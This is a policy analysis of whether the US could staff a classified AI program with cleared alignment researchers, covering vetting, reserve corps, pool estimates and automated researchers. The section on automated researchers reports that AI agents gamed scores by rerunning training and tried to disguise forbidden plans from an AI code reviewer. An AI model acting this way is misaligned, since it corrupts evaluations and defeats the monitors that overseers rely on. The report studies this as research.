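Companies face legal limits on how closely they can investigate their staff. A California employer that pays an outside firm to look into someone's background must tell that person the nature and scope of the inquiry, get their written permission and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't be shared with the candidate. Federal law also restricts employers from treating workers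 differently because of citizenship. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs. SpaceX had cited export rules, and the department later moved to drop the case.

The president's June memorandum, NSPM-11, offers willing AI companies help with vetting, which could be a way around the California problem. The text published by the White House gave the defense and energy secretaries, the intelligence director and the NSA director 120 days, until October 3, to develop the partnerships that might provide this help. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access, and that Congress could override the state procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs.

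The memorandum doesn't require any agency to vet anyone, and there seems to be no public account of such an arrangement. It also sets no standard for officials to use. If they applied the SEAD 4 guidelines as strictly as intelligence agencies do, a company that asked for help with its Chinese staff might find many of them refused. A researcher refused on secret evidence would have little chance to reply, and her employer would find it hard to ignore the officials' recommendation.

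Vetting also wouldn't remove the need for licenses. Most of the 210 non-citizens could keep working, but Chinese nationals on visas would still have to stay out of some weapons evaluations. The Commerce Department is supposed to decide each license application within 90 days if nobody appeals.

The OpenAI recorder case shows a weakness in any system that vets people according to their access. The accused engineer would have received the lightest checks unless his job involved unreleased models. Such a system protects model weights better than it protects conversations, so a company that relied on it would also need to search its rooms for recorders.

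### A reserve of cleared experts

The Institute for Law & AI proposed a national AI reserve corps in November 2025. The proposal addresses a different problem, which is that the government has too few specialists to handle an AI emergency and takes months to hire more. The government would vet and clear outside experts in advance, train them together, and call them up for short periods as special government employees, a category for temporary staff. Members would receive pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. The institute suggests that the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security or the National Institute of Standards and Technology could host the corps.

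The institute thinks a new body is necessary because existing hiring tools are too limited. One program lets agencies borrow staff and share the cost with their employers, but it excludes for-profit companies, where many alignment researchers work. Agencies can also hire consultants, but not to do the work of regular employees. A third authority gives agencies more flexibility in assigning duties but doesn't let them share costs. Even these quicker methods usually take three to six months, according to the institute.

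Clearing people beforehand matters especially for short appointments. Special government employees may serve at most 130 days in a year. If a researcher applied for a Top Secret clearance on the day of the crisis and waited 243 days, the average for contractors, she would wait longer than she could then work. A government reserve might also avoid the rule that bars contractors from building up a cache of cleared employees.

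The corps would not help foreigners. The institute acknowledges that only citizens can get the clearances it has in mind, which excludes a significant share of the AI experts in America. Its proposed clearance reforms include more investigators, wider use of interim clearances, better acceptance of other agencies' decisions, and a more lenient view of past drug use. These could help someone like Ross, the fictional evaluator who used cannabis, but they would not make noncitizens eligible.

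Its other proposals leave a little more room for foreigners. One is to keep experts on retainer through contracts that the government could activate in an emergency, and these experts could include foreigners if the work were unclassified. So could the AI National Security Strategic Reserve in NSPM-11. The president gave the Office of Personnel Management 120 days to begin setting it up and described its members only as "non-governmental AI talent", with no mention of citizenship or clearances. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI* interprets the reserve as an admission that the government can't permanently hire the people a crisis would require. Officials could let foreign members advise on public models or test methods, and call on cleared members for everything else.

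A reserve would also suit emergencies better than a standing program. Alignment training continues as long as developers train models, and a specialist who arrives for 130 days would spend part of that time learning how the system works. Reservists would have to report foreign travel and stay off drugs for years in return for a job they might never be called to do. Some of the roughly 250 alignment researchers who are US citizens would accept that, especially if they could keep their current jobs, but nobody has asked them.

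### What each route could deliver

The table below compares the routes. The last column is an estimate except where the law sets a cap, and it doesn't account for people who would fail vetting or decline. The rows can't be added together because the same Canadian could appear in several.

| Route | People it has carried, or its cap | Delay | Alignment researchers it could help |
|---|---|---|---|
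| Limited access authorization | Not published | Probably more than eight months; no interim access | None if the weights are Top Secret or in a compartment; perhaps 15 if they are Secret and shared with close allies |
| SCI exception for compelling need | Not published | Not published | Perhaps a handful |
| Naturalization under section 316(f) | Five people a year, in all fields | At least a year's residence, then a clearance | Five a year at most |
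| Ordinary naturalization | No cap | Five years with a green card, then a clearance | About 20 a year |
| Allied clearance | About two dozen Britons at Los Alamos; no count for AI | Under four months in 1943 once leaders had signed | Some of the 143 at British organizations |
| Unclassified safety work | No cap | None | About 70 non-citizens under a wide classification guide; up to 210 under a narrow one |
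| Graded vetting by companies | No cap; no count of people covered | Not published; up to 90 days more for a Commerce license | Most of the 210 non-citizens, if the models stay unclassified |
| Reserve corps | No members announced | Little in a crisis, if members are already cleared | No non-citizens for classified work; up to 250 citizens |

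## Could the eligible researchers staff the safety work? A worked estimate

The eligible pool is the number of alignment researchers whom the government could lawfully clear, who would pass vetting and who would accept the job. Five numbers multiplied together give an estimate:

eligible pool = researchers × share in the United States × share who are citizens × share who would pass vetting × share who would accept

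This example uses invented figures. If 60 percent of 1,000 researchers work in the United States, half of those are citizens, 90 percent of the citizens would pass vetting, and half of those would accept, the pool is 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 135. That excludes more than six in seven researchers, even though no single share is below half.

### Low, middle and high cases

The table uses the ranges from the earlier counts and refusal rates. Nobody has surveyed alignment researchers about classified work, so the range for acceptance is a wide guess.

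| Input | Low | Middle | High | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety researchers worldwide | 604 | 770 | 790 | Guessed from staff pages and web searches |
| Share in the United States | 60% | 60% | 70% | Inferred from employers' main offices |
| Share of those who are US citizens | 40% | 55% | 70% | Inferred from first degrees, MATS fellows and birthplaces |
| Share of citizens who would pass vetting | 85% | 90% | 95% | Guessed, using measured refusal rates for other applicants |
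| Share of those who would accept | 25% | 50% | 75% | Guessed |
| **Eligible pool** | **about 30** | **about 115** | **about 275** | |

Nobody has measured any of the inputs for alignment researchers. The middle case applies McAleese's 21 percent growth rate to his 2025 total. The high case starts from the same total but replaces his count of 15 researchers at OpenAI with Olson's 200, nearly all of whom presumably work in the United States.

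Olson's larger figures are a poor guide to alignment staff because they include people who protect users' mental health, outsiders who report bugs for a reward, and fellows on temporary contracts. Her column, also available as Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, explains that the London firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles for people doing safety work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low but declined to supply their own. Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, compared with McAleese's 40. Using that number too would raise the American total to about 630 and the high case to about 315.

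### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Input changed | Pool at the low value | Pool at the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers in the US (360 to 550) | 90 | 135 |
| Share who are citizens | 85 | 145 |
| Share who would pass vetting | 110 | 120 |
| Share who would accept | 55 | 170 |

The estimate depends most on the acceptance rate, partly because its range is the widest, since nobody has any data on it. An anonymous survey of a few hundred researchers, with a concrete description of the job, could narrow that range cheaply. Even a vetting refusal rate of 30 percent would cut the middle pool only to about 90, although vetting attracts more attention.

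The government can also influence the acceptance rate more easily than the other inputs. It could let researchers stay on a company's payroll, keep their shares and publish whatever doesn't reveal secrets. If it took over a developer in place, staff would have to quit to avoid the program, and fewer would probably do that than would turn down an outside offer.

The share of citizens among researchers could rise because foreigners stopped coming, which would not enlarge the pool of eligible people. Anthropic listed immigration policy as a risk to its recruitment when it filed to sell shares in October (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, found limited evidence that more talented Chinese researchers are choosing to stay in China. If 50 foreigners among the roughly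 460 researchers in the United States left and nobody replaced them, the share of citizens would rise from 55 to about 62 percent, but the program would have no more people to hire than before.

### How the inputs depend on one another

Multiplying the shares treats them as unrelated, but they aren't, because people who use drugs or have close family abroad are also more likely to dislike the restrictions that come with a clearance. If officials would refuse clearances to ten of 100 citizens, and 50 of the 100 would accept a job, multiplying gives 45 possible hires. The actual number could be anywhere from 40, if all ten would have accepted a job, to 50, if all ten would have declined.

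A higher citizen share probably means a lower pass rate in vetting, because the high estimate of that share counts more naturalized people, who more often have parents or property abroad. If 50 of every 70 citizens were American by birth and 95 percent of them passed, but only 80 percent of the 20 naturalized citizens did, the overall pass rate would be 91 percent, not the 95 percent in the high case.

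These two effects are small. Politics could matter much more, because it could lower several inputs together. If the administration revoked the clearances of a few prominent critics, some researchers would stop applying, managers would avoid sponsoring outspoken candidates, and some Americans would take jobs in London. If the people researchers most respect joined, many would follow, and if those people publicly refused, acceptance could fall well below half. The low and high cases are therefore both more likely than they would be if each input varied independently.

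### How many cleared researchers a program would need

Glass.ai's count implies safety teams of about 200 people at OpenAI, 119 at Anthropic and 50 at Google DeepMind. Going by these figures, a program with a safety staff of 100 would be in the normal range for a large developer.

The team could be much smaller. Aschenbrenner expected a core of a few hundred researchers at a secure site. If safety staff made up 3.4 percent of them, as they do of the four developers' workforce, a core of 300 would include about ten. The middle pool could fill those jobs eleven times over, but ten people could hardly study a frontier model's internals and also train, test and monitor it. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months just to examine one kind of misbehavior.

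At the middle values, about 230 citizens in the field could get a clearance. The table compares that number with the number of cleared jobs in the hypothetical safety staff of 100 and gives the acceptance rate each arrangement needs.

| Arrangement | Cleared jobs, weights secret | Acceptance needed | Cleared jobs, outputs and abilities secret too | Acceptance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program with a safety staff of 100 | 45 | 20% | 85 | 37% |
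| Three competing programs with 100 each | 135 | 59% | 255 | Over 100% |

One program could probably fill its jobs even if the acceptance rate were below the middle guess. Three programs with wide secrecy rules could not, even if every citizen who could be cleared accepted.

These rates assume that anyone in the pool can do any of the jobs, but an evaluator can't take over an interpretability project in a week. If nobody changes specialty, and the pool has the same mix of skills as the staff of 100, one program needs about 44 percent of the clearable citizens in each specialty that needs cleared staff. The middle guess of 50 percent is only slightly higher. Three programs would need about 130 percent.

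Competing programs would need more people than a central program, partly because they couldn't share staff. Each would train its own model and probably keep the weights in its own compartment, so an interpretability researcher approved for one model would know little about the others. The three programs would also each do some of the same work, such as building monitoring tools. A central program would do that work once and could put its best people on the most worrying model.

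On the other hand, a central program would have a single group of managers deciding whom to sponsor, and a researcher they distrusted could not do classified safety work anywhere else. With several programs, she could apply to another. Rival programs might also check each other's models if the government gave each team access to the other's, while a central program would have to set up a second team to check the first. If that second team had 20 people, who would also need clearances, the cleared jobs under the wide rule would rise from 85 to 105, close to the whole middle pool.

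A program that hired most of the pool would also take many people from universities, nonprofits and small companies, where they train newcomers and check developers' claims from outside.

### The people who lead the methods

A few senior people often decide what other researchers work on, which a headcount doesn't capture. According to Mint, one person was the main author of the 84-page document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Andrea Vallone, who founded a research team at OpenAI, recently moved to Anthropic, where she reports to Jan Leike, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Leike was OpenAI's head of safety research until May 2024. In 2023, OpenAI promised to spend a fifth of its computing power on controlling future AI and put Leike and Ilya Sutskever in charge of the team. Both left within a year, and OpenAI dissolved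 the team.

At the middle values, the chance that any particular researcher in the United States would be a citizen, pass vetting and accept is about one in four. If three people lead a method, the chance that the program gets none of them is about 42 percent (0.75³). A pool of 115 people could therefore include many interpretability researchers but nobody who had led a particular line of that work. Senior people may be more likely to be citizens because they have had longer to naturalize, but they also own more shares and have more offers.

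Public sources rarely give leading researchers' citizenship, so it is hard to say how many a citizenship rule would exclude. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian born in France, leads the safety nonprofit LawZero in Montreal, so he is outside the pool on both residence and citizenship. Profiles describe Sutskever, who was born in Russia, as Israeli-Canadian, but he may also have become an American citizen.

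There is more evidence about the people who build the models. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, it named 11 researchers who were joining. All were immigrants educated abroad, and seven were born in China, as Metz and Tan (2025) reported in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*. Some may since have become U.S. citizens. The list is weak evidence about alignment research, but it suggests that a field's top researchers can differ in birthplace from its workforce as a whole, since about half of the U.S. AI workforce is American-born.

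Losing a leader matters less when others can learn the method. Alignment researchers publish most of their techniques, and a capable engineer can run a published interpretability method without its inventor. The inventor is harder to replace when the method gives a strange result on a new model and someone must judge whether the model is deceptive or the method has failed.

### Training Americans from neighboring fields

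The program could enlarge the pool by teaching alignment to citizens who work in machine learning, mathematics or computer security, since there are many more of them than alignment researchers. More than half of the people who earned science and engineering doctorates at American universities from 2015 through 2017 were foreign nationals, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors more skilled immigration. Most computer science doctorates go to people born abroad, but American universities award more than 2,000 of these degrees a year, so even a minority share means several hundred go to citizens annually.

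Many people already want to make the move. If half of the roughly 2,200 applicants to MATS's summer 2026 program were American, as half of its fellows are, MATS turned away about 1,000 Americans. It presumably rejected many of them for good reasons, but 1,000 is nearly nine times the middle pool.

Training through a MATS fellowship with the shortest extension takes about 265 days, compared with 243 for a contractor's Top Secret clearance. A trainee could do both at once by learning on open-weight models, if the program had a specific job for her and sponsored her at the start. If the government began training someone when it classified the models, she would be ready about nine months later.

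The shortage of mentors is harder to solve than the shortage of applicants. If a quarter of the 115 people in the middle pool could each supervise three trainees, the program could add about 85 people a year, but its most experienced researchers would have less time for the model. Citizens from different fields would fit different jobs. Security specialists, who already know how to catch an employee who misuses access, could learn to monitor an AI system for the same behavior. Machine-learning engineers could move into alignment training fairly quickly. Mathematicians are the best fit for theory, which usually doesn't need a clearance, so recruiting them would do less to fill the cleared jobs.

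### Recruiting people who already hold clearances

AI companies hire from the intelligence agencies, but mostly to protect themselves from spies. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has hired people from the intelligence agencies to watch for threats among its own staff, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, citing the Financial Times. A classified program would need such people too, but they wouldn't fill its alignment jobs.

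The best candidates are probably the cleared scientists who already work with AI. The Institute for Law & AI names the national laboratories, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and federally funded research centers such as MITRE and RAND, but it describes the government's own teams as small and overextended. It also recommends that each agency list its AI security staff, their skills, and their clearances. Without such lists, nobody can say how many cleared people could move into alignment research.

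### Using AI systems as researchers

AI agents could lower the number of people a program needs. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner at Anthropic reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that they had used agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in language models, including deception, power seeking, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

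For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. It then read all the agents' scores and tried again. A method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result, combined over three to five public tests. Chen and colleagues hid one more test from the agents and disqualified methods that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

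The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also improved results on the hidden tests, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 percent for human researchers.

In follow-up runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23 to 29 percent of the gap. The check for damage was also loose. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them, but the methods passed because each drop was within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse in ability but can't show that ability is unchanged.

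The agents did better than the human researchers in the comparison. The 28 researchers each had at least a year's experience in technical safety and a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest, and they concede that researchers at leading developers might have done better with more time and resources. An agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, although the $4 doesn't include the chips that train the models.

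In 30 runs the team gave the agents a researcher's idea to start from, and those runs did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

Another experiment in the same study came closer to what a classified program would do. Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable Anthropic model, wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent on a simulated audit of its behavior, compared with 72 percent for the released version, which had the company's full training. Sonnet 5 reached 65 percent with about 2,400 training examples, though it could not change the training method.

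The main limit of the study is that every failure had a test, so the agents could improve by using a score to check their progress. They would have no such score for the failures a program would most need help with, which are those that nobody has seen before or that appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. Chen and colleagues note that they also did not check whether the gains survive the heavy further training on other tasks that a frontier developer would normally do.

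The agents also sometimes cheated, with confirmed cases in 39 of 1,601 methods. Most of the cheating agents reran the same training in the hope of a luckier score, but some tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI system that reviewed their code. None of the methods the team reported came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to evade detection could tamper with the scoring. Teams of agents may cause further problems. In separate research summarized on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, they produced more effective but less aligned work than single agents.

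In a classified program, agents could mostly replace people in alignment training, which accounts for 20 of the 100 hypothetical jobs. If five people with agents could do the work of those 20, the cleared jobs would fall from 45 to 30 when only the weights are secret, and from 85 to 70 when the outputs are too. Interpretability, the search for unknown failures, and checking the agents would still need people.

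The experiment also suggests a way to use foreign researchers. Methods the agents developed using a single test didn't generalize, so the agents needed people to assemble several good tests. Foreign researchers could build such tests on small open-weight models, and cleared staff could adapt them and run the agents on the classified model. This would fail if the program classified its tests, as the government did with its benchmark for cyberattack skill.

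### Whether the pool is large enough

The strongest argument that the pool suffices is that few people do this work now. McAleese counted 85 safety researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2025, or about 110 if those teams grew as fast as the field. The middle pool of 115 is at least that large. One program would also not have to clear all its safety staff, because foreigners could do the theory and the work on open-weight models. Officials could probably fill the cleared jobs and train replacements within a year if they chose a narrow classification guide, started vetting early and let people stay on company payrolls. Automated researchers would make this easier, even if they handled only the failures that already have tests.

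The case against uses the same numbers. Three developers' present staffing is a low standard for a government project on a technology the government considers dangerous enough to classify. Commenting on his own *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese suggested that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on major technical problems. He based this on a rough comparison with past projects that he made with ChatGPT. The whole field is much smaller than that, and the middle pool is about a seventh of the field. Another commenter estimated that the effort to make AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year, compared with 21 percent for technical safety, so the number of people needed is probably rising faster than the number available.

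The argument that the pool is large enough is much stronger for a single program with a narrow guide than for several competing programs or a wide guide. It depends heavily on half of the eligible citizens agreeing to join, and it is little evidence that the program would get the people who would notice a new kind of failure. If acceptance and the other inputs were all near their low values, the pool of 30 would include about seven interpretability researchers for 25 interpretability jobs.
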